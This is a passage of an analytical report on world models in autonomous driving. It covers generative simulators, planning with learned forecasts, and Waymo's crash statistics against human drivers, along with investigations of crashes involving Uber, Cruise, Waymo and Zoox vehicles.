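Several companies now generate the whole scene instead of rebuilding it. Waymo (2026) adapted Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind, into the Waymo World Model, which produces matching camera and lidar data. Because Genie 3 learned from a very large, varied set of videos, the adapted model can simulate situations that Waymo's cars have never met, such as a tornado or an elephant on the road. Engineers can change the weather with a written prompt, rearrange the road and the other road users, or replay a recorded drive with different driving, for example to test whether the car could safely have proceeded where it yielded. Waymo presents the model as a way to prepare its software for rare events and to set a stricter safety benchmark, but gives no figure for how much any policy improved.

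Wayve's GAIA-3, launched in December 2025, has 15 billion parameters, twice as many as GAIA-2. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that Wayve trained it on ten times as much data, from several continents and types of vehicle. According to EVMagz, GAIA-3 is meant for evaluating driving systems in realistic simulation, including dangerous "what-if" versions of a scene, so that evaluation doesn't rely only on road tests. Simulated tests can show engineers where a policy fails, but improving the policy is a separate step.

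*NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes a video model trained on about 21,000 hours of driving. Its single-camera version produces 68 frames a second on one graphics processor, more than twice real-time speed. The model generates realistic images from a text description of the weather and lighting, its previous frames, and a plain drawing of the scene that shows lanes as lines and road users as boxes.

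The boxes come from a recording or a separate traffic model, which determines where each vehicle goes. OmniDreams, the video model, generates each vehicle's appearance. It also generates details such as a pedestrian's moving legs, but the traffic model determines whether the driver behind brakes.

OmniDreams also generates video in blocks of 8 frames with one camera or 16 with four cameras, which is 0.27 or 0.53 seconds at 30 frames per second. NVIDIA's simulator fixes the paths of the car and everyone around it at the start of each block, so a policy may be unable to respond to a pedestrian for up to half a second. That delay is several times the latency of the fastest driving networks, which matters when testing fast reactions.

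To check OmniDreams as a testing tool, NVIDIA ran four policies through 501 scenes, once with images from OmniDreams and once with images from a 3D reconstruction of the recorded streets. The policies ranked in the same order both times. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because three of the four were the same policy with four, two and one cameras, and the one-camera version would be expected to do worst of the three. The test also compared OmniDreams with another simulator, not with real driving.

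None of these three models has a published result showing that a policy drove better after training inside it. The best evidence for this kind of training comes from the much smaller comma.ai model and from *World Engine*.

### Prediction as a training exercise

A world model can also help a policy that never drives inside it. *Enhancing End-to-End Autonomous Driving with Latent World Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025) gives a driving network an extra task during training. The network compresses the camera images into a description of the scene and plans a path from it. A small world model, LAW, uses the description and the planned path to predict the description half a second later. Training penalises the difference between this prediction and the description computed from the real images at that time.

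This penalty also changes the part of the network that processes the images. To make the next description predictable, that part has to record things that affect the future, such as where the road goes and which vehicles are moving. The network outputs the path before the world model runs, so the car can drive without the world model.

The extra task clearly improved the network's planned paths, raising its NAVSIM score from 77.5 to 84.6. Its score for closed-loop driving in CARLA rose from 67.9 to 70.1, but that difference is within the spread between repeated runs, so the gain in driving is uncertain.

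Li and colleagues also varied how far ahead the world model predicted, using open-loop tests on nuScenes.

| Prediction horizon in training | Average distance from the human's path | Planned paths with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 0.71 m | 0.41% |
| 0.5 s | 0.61 m | 0.30% |
| 1.5 s | 0.58 m | 0.25% |
| 3 s | 0.63 m | 0.27% |
| 10 s | 0.72 m | 0.43% |

There is little to learn from predicting the scene half a second ahead, because it has barely changed. The benefit disappears at ten seconds, when the scene has changed so much that the prediction is mostly guesswork. The distance from the human's path fell to 0.61 m when the world model received both the scene and the car's planned path, but only to 0.68 m when it received the scene alone.

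NVIDIA tried a larger version of the same idea by turning OmniDreams into a driving policy. It kept the network that had learned to generate video and added a small part that outputs a path. The policy would not generate video on the road, and its main network runs only once per plan. The policy collided in 4.2% of 574 simulated 20-second scenes, compared with 6.9% for Alpamayo 1.5, an NVIDIA policy that builds on a language model and has about five times as many parameters.

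NVIDIA calls this result preliminary. Most of the difference came from rear collisions, which fell from 5.3% to 3.0% and depend partly on how the simulated traffic behind the car behaves. Front collisions hardly changed, going from 1.0% to 0.9%, or from about six scenes to five. The two policies also differ in many ways besides the video training, and NVIDIA did not report results for the new policy without that training, so its contribution is unknown.

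### Planning with a world model in the car

The most direct use of a learned world model is to plan with it on the road. Yann LeCun proposed this for unfamiliar situations in 2022 and worked on a recent test of it, *AD-E2E-JEPA* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained no driving policy because they wanted to measure what a world model contributes on its own.

Their model predicts compressed descriptions of the front-camera image instead of the image itself. LeCun calls this design a *joint-embedding predictive architecture*, or JEPA. To plan, a program predicts the description of the scene four seconds along each of 256 standard paths and picks the path whose prediction is closest to a goal. The goal in these tests was the real camera image from four seconds later in the recording, so the planner was given an image of where the human driver had ended up and only had to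 find the way there.

The table shows results on the second version of NAVSIM, which scores planned paths from 0 to 100 on more criteria than the first. Zhu and colleagues measured the planning times on an NVIDIA A100, a graphics processor for data centres.

| Method | Time per plan | Distance travelled meanwhile at 13 m/s | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM, an earlier small world model, 256 paths | 0.7 s | 9 m | 39.8 |
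| AD-E2E-JEPA, 256 paths | 0.8 s | 10 m | 67.3 |
| AD-E2E-JEPA, 1,024 paths | 2.5 s | 33 m | 70.5 |
| AD-E2E-JEPA, 8,192 paths | 18.2 s | 237 m | 72.9 |
| Imitation policy, without pretraining the compressing part | not reported | – | 80.2 |
| Imitation policy, with that part pretrained in the world model | not reported | – | 85.4 |

Two earlier models of the same kind took 92 and 101 seconds per plan, so 0.8 seconds is a large improvement, but it is still too slow for a car in traffic. At city speed, the car travels 10 m in that time before it can act on what it saw, and a path that was safe when the computation began may be blocked when it ends. A fast control loop could keep the car on its previous path in the meantime, but it couldn't respond to a pedestrian who had just stepped out.

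The scores are a bigger problem than the delay. Even with the photograph and 18 seconds of computation, the planner did worse than a policy that imitated human drivers and had neither. One explanation from Zhu and colleagues is that the model learned to measure how close a predicted scene is to the goal, not how safe the path is. Without the safety multipliers in NAVSIM's formula, the planner with 256 paths scored 84.1. It often found roughly the right place to go, but it ended about 4 m away on average, which can put a car in the next lane.

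As in LAW, the same model was more useful in training than during the drive. Zhu and colleagues kept the part that compresses the image description, discarded the part that predicts, and trained an imitation policy on top. This policy scored 85.4, compared with 80.2 when the compressing part started from random values.

*ActWorld-JEPA* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that planning with a world model can be fast. An ordinary trained planner first proposes 32 paths and scores each one. A world model then predicts how the scene would develop over four seconds along each path, and a small network raises or lowers each score by a limited amount. Together these steps take about 47 milliseconds on one consumer graphics card, not counting image preparation and data transfer. At 13 m/s, a car travels 0.6 m in that time.

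On the original NAVSIM test, the system scored 94.1, compared with 94.8 for the recorded human drivers. When Song and colleagues gave all 32 paths the same predicted future, so that the model no longer predicted the effect of each choice, the score fell to 92.0. Predicting those effects therefore added about two points here. Drive-JEPA, a closely related system that makes no such predictions on the road, scored 93.7. The 0.4-point lead over it may overstate the improvement, because Song and colleagues adjusted the final step of their system using scores from the test set.

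NAVSIM also can't show the main benefit expected of such a planner. Its traffic doesn't react, so a model gets no credit for predicting that a driver would make room. The clearest closed-loop evidence is still the CARLA merging test by Villaflor and colleagues, in which a car that predicted how others would respond to it got stuck far less often. That model used the positions of vehicles and lanes, not images.

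### How much the other drivers' responses matter

Developers disagree about how much of the world a world model has to get right. In 2021 Dian Chen, Vladlen Koltun and Philipp Krähenbühl took the simplest position in *Learning to drive from a world on rails*. They assumed that everything except the car moves exactly as it did in the recording, whatever the car does. They then only had to model how the car responds to its own controls, which is simple. For each recorded moment, they used the Bellman equation to calculate the value of every action from many possible positions and speeds, and they used these values to train a policy that drives from camera images.

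The assumption is false, yet the policy ranked first on the CARLA leaderboard at the time. It scored 25% higher than the previous best and used one-fortieth as much training data. Keeping to the lane, stopping at red lights and not hitting the car in front require little knowledge of how other road users would respond. The comma.ai tests are consistent with this, since practice in a frozen scene was enough to teach steering.

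Goff and colleagues nevertheless list the frozen scene as a basic limit of reprojection and call it the *counterfactual problem*. They expect learned models to overcome such limits with more data and computing power. But more data may not be enough, because each recording contains only what happened after the action the driver chose.

Suppose the recordings contain 1,000 moments in which a car waits beside a tight gap. The driver moved over in 100 of them, nearly always after the driver behind the gap had slowed slightly, and was let in 95 times. A model that doesn't capture this slowing learns that moving over makes people yield 95% of the time. If only half of all drivers would yield to a car that moved over without waiting for them to slow, a policy trained in this model would be dangerously aggressive. Ten times as many recordings from the same kind of drivers would give the model a more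 precise estimate of the same wrong number.

Future anchoring may strengthen this bias. Because the comma.ai model has to reach the recorded outcome, it sometimes changes the surroundings to make that outcome possible. In one of comma.ai's published examples, it turns a traffic light green. This is harmless when a policy is learning to return to the middle of the lane, but a policy learning when to merge would be training in traffic where gaps tend to open for it.

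*ActWorld-JEPA* has a different form of the problem. In training, only the path the human drove has a real future to compare with the prediction. Nothing directly corrects the predictions for other paths, so the model has to generalise from other scenes in which drivers did something similar. Song and colleagues leave tests with reactive traffic to future work.

NVIDIA and *World Engine* use one model for how things look and another for how road users move. Engineers can then replace the traffic model, or make some vehicles aggressive and others hesitant, without retraining the image generator. Waymo's engineers can likewise set the behaviour of other road users by hand. Realistic images in such simulators don't guarantee that the simulated drivers behave realistically, but image quality still matters because a policy trained on badly drawn lane markings or traffic lights will learn the wrong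 response to real ones.

Self-play avoids the bias from recordings because its policies also try bad merges and learn from the results, though only among copies of themselves. Of the work covered here, only *World Engine* directly measures how much learned traffic adds to a policy's training, which is the 11-point gain in success rate in rare scenes. *World Engine* reports that its traffic model is least reliable for pedestrians, cyclists and other road users who don't keep to lanes.

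## What deployed fleets and crash investigations show

By the end of June 2026, Waymo, which runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States, had logged 271.3 million miles on public roads with nobody at the wheel. Fleet records of this size show how often such cars crash, but investigators have to examine individual crashes to find out why.

### What Waymo runs

In Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, the company's head of AI foundations, describes its move from many specialised programs, such as one for detecting pedestrians and another for reading traffic lights, to a few large trained models. Large "teacher" models train smaller ones that fit on the car's computer. The cars carry cameras, lidar and radar. They also use a detailed stored map as an input, which leaves more computing power for whatever has changed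 since the map was made.

Waymo adds a separate layer of onboard software to its driving models, so its design is not purely end-to-end. This layer checks every path the models propose against physical limits and traffic law, and blocks any path that breaks a limit or risks a collision. To judge collision risk, it needs some estimate of where other road users will be when the car gets there, even if it only assumes constant velocity or a worst case. Waymo's cars were also making explicit forecasts in 2023, when the company blamed one forecast for two collisions.

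Waymo does much of its training and testing in simulation. It reports tens of billions of simulated miles, in which the other traffic responds to the car, and the Waymo World Model can generate scenes that its fleet has never encountered. Waymo's cars have used forecasts and have been trained with a world model, so their record can't show how well a car would drive without one or the other.

### Waymo's crash rates

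On its safety page, Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers on the same kinds of road in the same areas. The table gives crashes per million miles up to June 2026, whoever was at fault.

| Outcome | Human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | −82% |

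Waymo's cars had about 3 crashes with a serious injury or a death, while human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. The difference is too large to be due to chance.

Earlier studies reached similar results on fewer miles. In 2025, Kristofer Kusano, John Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo published a peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, covering 56.7 million miles. According to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*, it found 85% fewer serious injuries, 96% fewer crashes at intersections and 92% fewer with pedestrians. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, used insurance claims instead of police reports in a study that Waymo's safety page lists as still under peer review. Across 25 million miles, it found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers.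 Compared with people driving the newest cars, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

The comparison has limits, most of which Waymo lists itself. It covers only surface streets because Waymo has driven few miles on freeways. It doesn't compare deaths separately because the fleet hasn't driven far enough for a meaningful comparison. Waymo also raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported nationally, a figure that may not fit the cities where it operates. Waymo doesn't apply this correction to the airbag and serious-injury figures, which show reductions at least as large.

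The human average also includes drivers who were drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Waymo would like to compare its cars with attentive, sober drivers, but nobody records how many miles those people drive.

### Tesla's system and its record

Tesla has gone further than Waymo towards a single network. In October 2025 Ashok Elluswamy, then the company's vice-president for AI software, described a network that takes in camera video, the route and the car's own motion and outputs the next steering and acceleration commands. He said the same network could also output readable intermediate results, such as a 3D map of occupied space, and that Tesla tested it in a simulator learned from its driving data. Tesla's approach is therefore closer than Waymo's to learning everything from experience, though Tesla still uses a world model, the simulator, in its data centre.

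The two companies also collect experience differently. Lambert (2026) points out in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* that Tesla trains on data from customers' cars, which carry only cameras and whose drivers remain legally responsible. Waymo argues that driving with a human ready to step in can't teach a system what driving without one does. Waymo has a commercial interest in that argument, but the human driver does make Tesla's safety record hard to interpret.

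Tesla publishes the distance its customers drive between crashes with Full Self-Driving switched on. According to Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), the insurer Lemonade examined Tesla's data and concluded that the software was enough safer than human driving to justify halving the price of insurance. But a crash rate with a supervising driver measures the software and the driver together. If the software alone would crash once every 50,000 miles and the driver prevented 99 of every 100 of those crashes, the record would show one crash every 5 million miles. An insurer can price that combination without knowing which of them prevented the crashes.

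### Why fleet totals cannot separate sensing from forecasting

Waymo's crash rate measures the combined effect of many differences between its cars and the average human driver. The cars respond quickly, watch every direction, forecast what others will do, keep to speed limits, and never drive drunk.

A breakdown by type of crash looks more promising. The table shows injury crashes over the full 271.3 million miles.

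| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vehicle only | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |

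Forecasting may explain only part of the 96%. It could help at intersections, where a car may have to commit itself for several seconds, as when turning left. But people also crash there because they run a red light or never look to one side, and a car that obeys the lights and has cameras all round would avoid many of those crashes without forecasting.

Rear-end crashes show the smallest improvement, although quick reactions might be expected to help with them, probably because a car can do little about being hit from behind. In September 2026 a Waymo was standing at a red light in Atlanta when another car pulled into its lane and hit it from behind, according to the company's crash report, reprinted in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. Neither faster sensing nor a better forecast would have prevented that. Similarly, Uber's test cars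 had 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018, excluding the fatal one described below, and 25 of them were rear-end crashes in which another vehicle hit the test car.

Quick reactions can cause rear-end crashes, because a car that brakes sharply for a false alarm may surprise the driver behind. Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, recalled nearly 1,200 vehicles that braked hard unnecessarily, which in some cases led to collisions and injuries. Totals by crash type don't show how often unnecessary braking leads to crashes involving Waymo's cars.

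Comparing software versions would be a cleaner test, but Waymo pools them all because, it says, dividing the miles would leave too few crashes to compare. A rough calculation supports this. Suppose Waymo drove 10 million miles with its normal software and another 10 million with a cruder forecaster that raised injury crashes by half. It could expect about 7 injury crashes with the normal software and 10 with the cruder forecaster, a difference that often arises by chance. To detect the effect reliably, Waymo would need well over 100 million miles with each version. It would also have to put passengers in cars it expected to crash more often.

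### Tempe, 2018

The best-documented crash of a self-driving car happened in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018, when an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates serious transport accidents, reconstructed what the software did. The car was driving at 44 to 45 mph (about 20 m/s). Its radar first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet (107 m) away.

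| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | What it forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | no path; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | unknown object | standing still |
| 4.2 | vehicle | standing still |
| 3.9 | vehicle | driving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternately vehicle and unknown object | alternately the two forecasts above |
| 2.6 | bicycle | standing still |
| 2.5 | bicycle | riding along the next lane |
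| 1.5 | unknown object | standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane; emergency |

Whenever the software reclassified the pedestrian, it tracked her as a new object and dropped her earlier positions from the forecast. With only one position, it couldn't calculate her velocity, so it treated her as stationary. The radar couldn't supply the velocity either, because she was walking across its line of sight.

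The software also forecast her path wrongly when it had some history. Between 2.5 and 1.5 seconds before impact, it consistently classified her as a bicycle and had up to a second of her positions. It still forecast that she would travel along the next lane, because it assigned each type of object a typical goal, and a bicycle's goal was to follow its lane. It had no such goal for a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk. It could have forecast her path from her measured speed, but only if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian, which it never did.

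Faster sensing would not have helped, because more frames per second would only have given the software more chances to reclassify her. Judging by the lane widths, she walked roughly 9 m in the 5.6 seconds, an ordinary brisk pace. If she walked steadily, a constant-velocity forecast from a few of her positions would have predicted several seconds in advance that she would be in front of the car.

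Uber's car had enough time to stop, but its first correct forecast came 1.2 seconds before impact, almost a second too late. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and let it increase by only 5 m/s² each second, so reaching full braking took 1.4 seconds. Under those limits, stopping from 20 m/s takes about 42 m. The car covered that distance in 2.1 seconds, so it had to start braking at least that long before impact.

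A rule for emergencies then made the outcome worse. Uber's software held back hard braking for one second after detecting an emergency, to prevent violent braking for false alarms. During that second, it checked the hazard and waited for the human operator to act. It would then brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Hard braking could no longer do so, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The operator had been looking down for most of the last six seconds, and her phone was streaming a television programme. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

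With the delay removed but braking still building up slowly, the car would have hit her at roughly 34 mph. After the crash, Uber also raised the limit on how quickly braking could build up to 20 m/s² per second. With both changes, the car would still have hit her, but at about 23 mph, which would have reduced the harm.

Uber replayed the sensor data recorded in the crash through its September 2018 software, which kept an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber said this version recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, forecast that she would cross the car's path, and began to brake more than 4 seconds before that time. The new version also contained other changes, so the improvement can't be attributed to the kept positions alone.

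Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times before the crash, and their operators told investigators that they occasionally met people crossing between intersections. The cars' forecasts didn't use that experience, because programmers decided which goals a pedestrian could have. A policy trained on those drives might have learned that people cross there, if the recordings included enough such crossings.

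### Forecasts that outweighed what the sensors measured

Five years later, on 23 March 2023, a Cruise robotaxi ran into the back of a San Francisco city bus. The bus, which had two sections joined by a flexible coupling, was pulling out from a stop ahead of the car. According to the company's account, quoted in *The Truth About Cars* article *GM's Cruise Recalls 300 AVs After San Francisco Bus Crash*, the car's software detected both sections. As the bus moved into the car's lane, its rear section hid the front one, and soon afterwards the bus began to slow down.

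The software kept predicting the motion of the bus's hidden front section. Cruise told the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) in its recall filing that the software could treat this section as still moving forward and predict that the rear section would follow it, even while the bus was slowing. The car braked too late and hit the bus at about 10 mph, according to The Robot Report. Cruise updated the software in all 300 affected cars within two days.

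This case supports the argument for reacting. The rear of the bus was in plain view directly ahead, and the car could measure the gap continuously. If the car was 10 m behind at the same speed and the bus slowed at 1.5 m/s², after two seconds the gap would be 7 m and the closing speed 3 m/s. Hard braking would then bring the closing speed to zero before the gap shrank by another metre. A simple rule for following the vehicle ahead would have prevented the collision, as would a constant-velocity forecast of the rear section, updated with each measurement.

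Cruise's software prioritized its estimate of something it could no longer see over a measurement of something it could see. Tracking hidden things is still useful, as with the child who ran behind the parked lorry.

On 11 December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck a few minutes apart. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, so that it stuck out across a turn lane and a traffic lane. The tow truck drove on after the first collision, and then the second Waymo hit the pickup. Nobody was hurt. When Waymo recalled 444 vehicles in February 2024, it said its software had wrongly predicted the pickup's motion because the pickup and the tow truck kept pointing in different directions.

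Vehicles nearly always travel roughly the way they point, so a forecaster that relies on heading is usually right. Here the measured movement was better evidence, because a towed vehicle moves steadily with the truck in front. Assuming constant velocity would probably have predicted its path well. The second collision also shows a risk that human drivers don't share to the same degree. Every car in the fleet ran the same software and would make the same mistake in the same situation, and one car's collision couldn't change how the others drove within minutes. Waymo began installing a correction nine days later.

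In May 2025 Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recalled 270 vehicles because their software could misjudge another vehicle's path. The recall followed a collision in Las Vegas the month before. A car was slowly approaching the road from the side, and the robotaxi's software predicted that it would keep going, but it stopped. The robotaxi braked hard but couldn't avoid it. *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？* ("Why do world models get stuck at roadworks?"), a 2026 article in the Chinese trade column 具身研习社, lists the recall among several that came from combined failures of perception, forecasting and planning.

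A constant-velocity forecast would have made the same mistake, because the other car was moving until it stopped. A driver who creeps towards a road may go or wait, and she may not have decided yet. A plan that is safe in both cases would have helped, like those made by the contingency planner that Bouzidi and colleagues tested on nuPlan. Faster sensing would have shown the stop slightly sooner, but perhaps not soon enough.

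### Santa Monica, 2026

On 23 January 2026, at about 8:30 a.m., a Waymo without passengers hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) draws on video from the school and the car. Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the fifth and ran across the road between it and a large SUV ahead. The Waymo, coming the other way at 17 mph, braked but hit her, causing minor injuries.

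*A commitment to transparency and road safety* (Waymo, 2026) reports that a Waymo car detected a pedestrian as soon as she began to emerge from behind an SUV, and slowed to under 6 mph before hitting her. Waymo estimated from a model that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. Impact energy rises with the square of speed, so the car hit her with less than a fifth of the energy estimated for the human driver.

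Most of this difference came from braking a few tenths of a second earlier. If both braked at 7 m/s², the Waymo braked over about 3.6 m and the human driver would have braked over only 1.3 m. A car at 17 mph (7.6 m/s) covers the extra 2.3 m in 0.3 seconds. This is good evidence that quick sensing matters when a person appears from behind an obstacle, though the human in the comparison is Waymo's own model.

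The comparison also assumes the human would have been driving at 17 mph. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on automated vehicle safety, told Axios that a careful driver would have slowed down during school drop-off, or taken another route, and avoided the panic stop. He added that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but a much worse safety record.

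Koopman's point can be put into numbers. Steady braking over a given distance takes the same amount off the square of the speed, whatever the speed at the start. The Waymo went from 17 mph to 6 mph, so the same braking over the same distance would have brought it to a complete stop from

√(17² − 6²) ≈ 15.9 mph

A car driving about 1 mph slower would therefore have stopped just short of her, if she had appeared at the same distance. The speed limit there was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended only about 40 feet (12 m) earlier. At 15 mph, the Waymo would have stopped with a little room to spare. The human driver in Waymo's model, with a total reaction time of half a second, would have had to be driving below about 13 mph to stop before reaching her.

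By the same figures, responding 0.07 seconds sooner would also have prevented the contact. The car was still moving at 6 mph when it reached the girl and needed about another half metre to stop, a distance it had covered in 0.07 seconds at its original speed. The extra 0.07 seconds would have been enough only because of where she came out. If she had appeared a metre closer, the car would still have hit her, but a car travelling at 10 mph would have stopped in time.

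Slowing down before anyone is visible requires some expectation that a child may be there. This could be an explicit estimate, as in the planner by Wang, Jia and colleagues, or a habit learned in training, like the one Alberti, the policy trained by self-play on images, acquired at blind corners. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) notes that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. The regulator opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough given these conditions. The NTSB, which is also investigating, had not determined a cause when it published its account in March.

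### Floods, closed lanes and school buses

Several of Waymo's other failures did not involve mispredicting how a road user would move. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. The flood, which The Washington Times (2026) reported was in San Antonio, Texas, swept the car away. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles.

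The sensors had worked and nothing in the scene was changing quickly, but the car misjudged what would happen if it drove into the water. A world model is meant to predict the results of the car's own actions, although a policy trained on enough floods could also learn to stop. Waymo's immediate remedy involved no learning. The company used weather rules and map changes to keep its cars away from places and times with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads while it worked on a permanent solution.

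Freeway roadworks led to another recall that summer, of 3,871 vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six occasions in April when Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs and into construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where work was under way. Waymo said the software sometimes failed to recognise the zone and sometimes gave priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The company suspended freeway driving, changed the software to address both problems, and made the cars slow down when they detected a possible construction zone. It resumed freeway trips on 25 June.

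The cones and signs stood still and these cars had seconds to read them, so neither a faster camera nor a better forecast of other drivers would have kept the cars out of the closed lanes. Nebot and Berrio Perez had reported that networks trained on millions of hours of driving respond suitably to construction zones. That may be true most of the time, but thirteen errors in three days of the record show that extensive experience doesn't guarantee it, even with maps and a separate safety check. Waymo's comparison with human drivers excludes freeways, so it doesn't include these events.

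Waymo's cars have had similar trouble with the rule against passing stopped school buses. In Atlanta and Austin they drove past buses that had their red lights flashing and stop arms out. Waymo recalled the software in December 2025 and said that the correction had been in place since 17 November. According to The Machine Record, a public register of incidents with robots, the regulator began to examine in November 2026 whether the correction had worked. Nobody had reported a collision, but most of the incidents reported to the regulator had happened after the correction, which shows that a company can learn of a failure from its fleet and train on it without removing it.

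### The cases by cause

| Case | Cause | Would faster sensing have helped? | Would a better forecast have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe, 2018 | Forecast: software dropped her earlier positions and assigned the wrong goal | No | Yes; constant velocity would probably have been enough |
| Cruise, San Francisco, 2023 | Forecast: hidden front of the bus outweighed its visible rear | No | Yes; so would simply following the measured gap |
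| Two Waymos, Phoenix, 2023 | Forecast: pickup pointed one way and moved another | No | Yes; constant velocity would probably have been enough |
| Zoox, Las Vegas, 2025 | Forecast: car expected to keep going stopped | Perhaps | Yes, if it had allowed for both outcomes |
| Waymo, Santa Monica, 2026 | Hidden pedestrian and a speed slightly too high to stop | Yes, by 0.07 s | Yes, by expecting a hidden child |
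| Waymo, flooded road, 2026 | Judgement: car detected the water and drove on | No | Only a prediction of what the water would do to the car |
| Waymo, construction zones, 2026 | Recognition or wrong priorities | No | No |
| Waymo, school buses, 2025–26 | Failure to obey a stop signal | No | No |
| Waymo, Atlanta, 2026 | Another driver hit a stationary car | No | No |

Four of the nine cases come from wrong forecasts, but this is not strong evidence that driverless cars most need better forecasting. In Tempe, San Francisco and Phoenix, the more elaborate forecast did worse than the simplest one probably would have. Those cars would have been safer if they had predicted less and relied more on measured motion. This fits the simulator tests, in which assuming constant velocity was hard to beat over short horizons. Only the Las Vegas collision required a forecast that accounted for a driver's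 undecided intention, and only the Santa Monica one required a forecast that accounted for a hidden person.

Faster sensing would clearly have changed the result only in the Santa Monica crash. But the table leaves out every crash that fast sensing prevented, so it doesn't show that fast sensing is unimportant.

### Crashes that did not happen

Companies have to report collisions to NHTSA, even very minor ones, but not cases where a car braked in time or slowed down early because its software expected another vehicle to cut in. Crash records therefore show how forecasts and sensors fail, but not how often they succeed.

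Crash investigators can find the crashes that forecasting causes, but not the ones it prevents. Suppose a fleet meets 100,000 drivers who are about to cut in. Without forecasts, the cars would hit 60 of them. With forecasts, they avoid all 60 but hit two others because a forecast was wrong. Investigators would find only those two crashes, although forecasting had reduced the total by 58. Crash reports also miss the benefit of quick reactions, because a fleet that always brakes in time for braking vans produces no reports about them.

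Comparing a fleet's crash rate with the estimated rate for human drivers partly corrects for this, because it accounts for crashes that human drivers would have had. Waymo's cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than expected, but the comparison can't show why any particular crash was avoided.

Investigators are also more likely to blame a forecast when the car makes one explicitly. Uber, Cruise and Waymo could each compare what the software had predicted with what happened. If an end-to-end policy had hit the bus in San Francisco, its developers might have found no wrong output except the path itself. They would probably have recorded a planning error or a gap in the training data, even if the network had internally predicted that the bus would keep moving. A design without a forecasting module will therefore appear to have fewer forecasting failures, whether or not it is safer.

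Replaying the many encounters in which a car avoided a collision could recover some of the missing evidence. Each could be run with the forecast, with constant velocity instead, and with an added delay. Uber replayed the recording of its Tempe crash and showed that new software would have braked in time. Waymo already uses a program called the Critic to search the millions of miles its cars drive each week for poor driving, and it can simulate how traffic would have responded if the car had acted differently. The results of such replays would depend on how realistically the simulated drivers behaved, which is least certain in the merges and turns where forecasts matter most.
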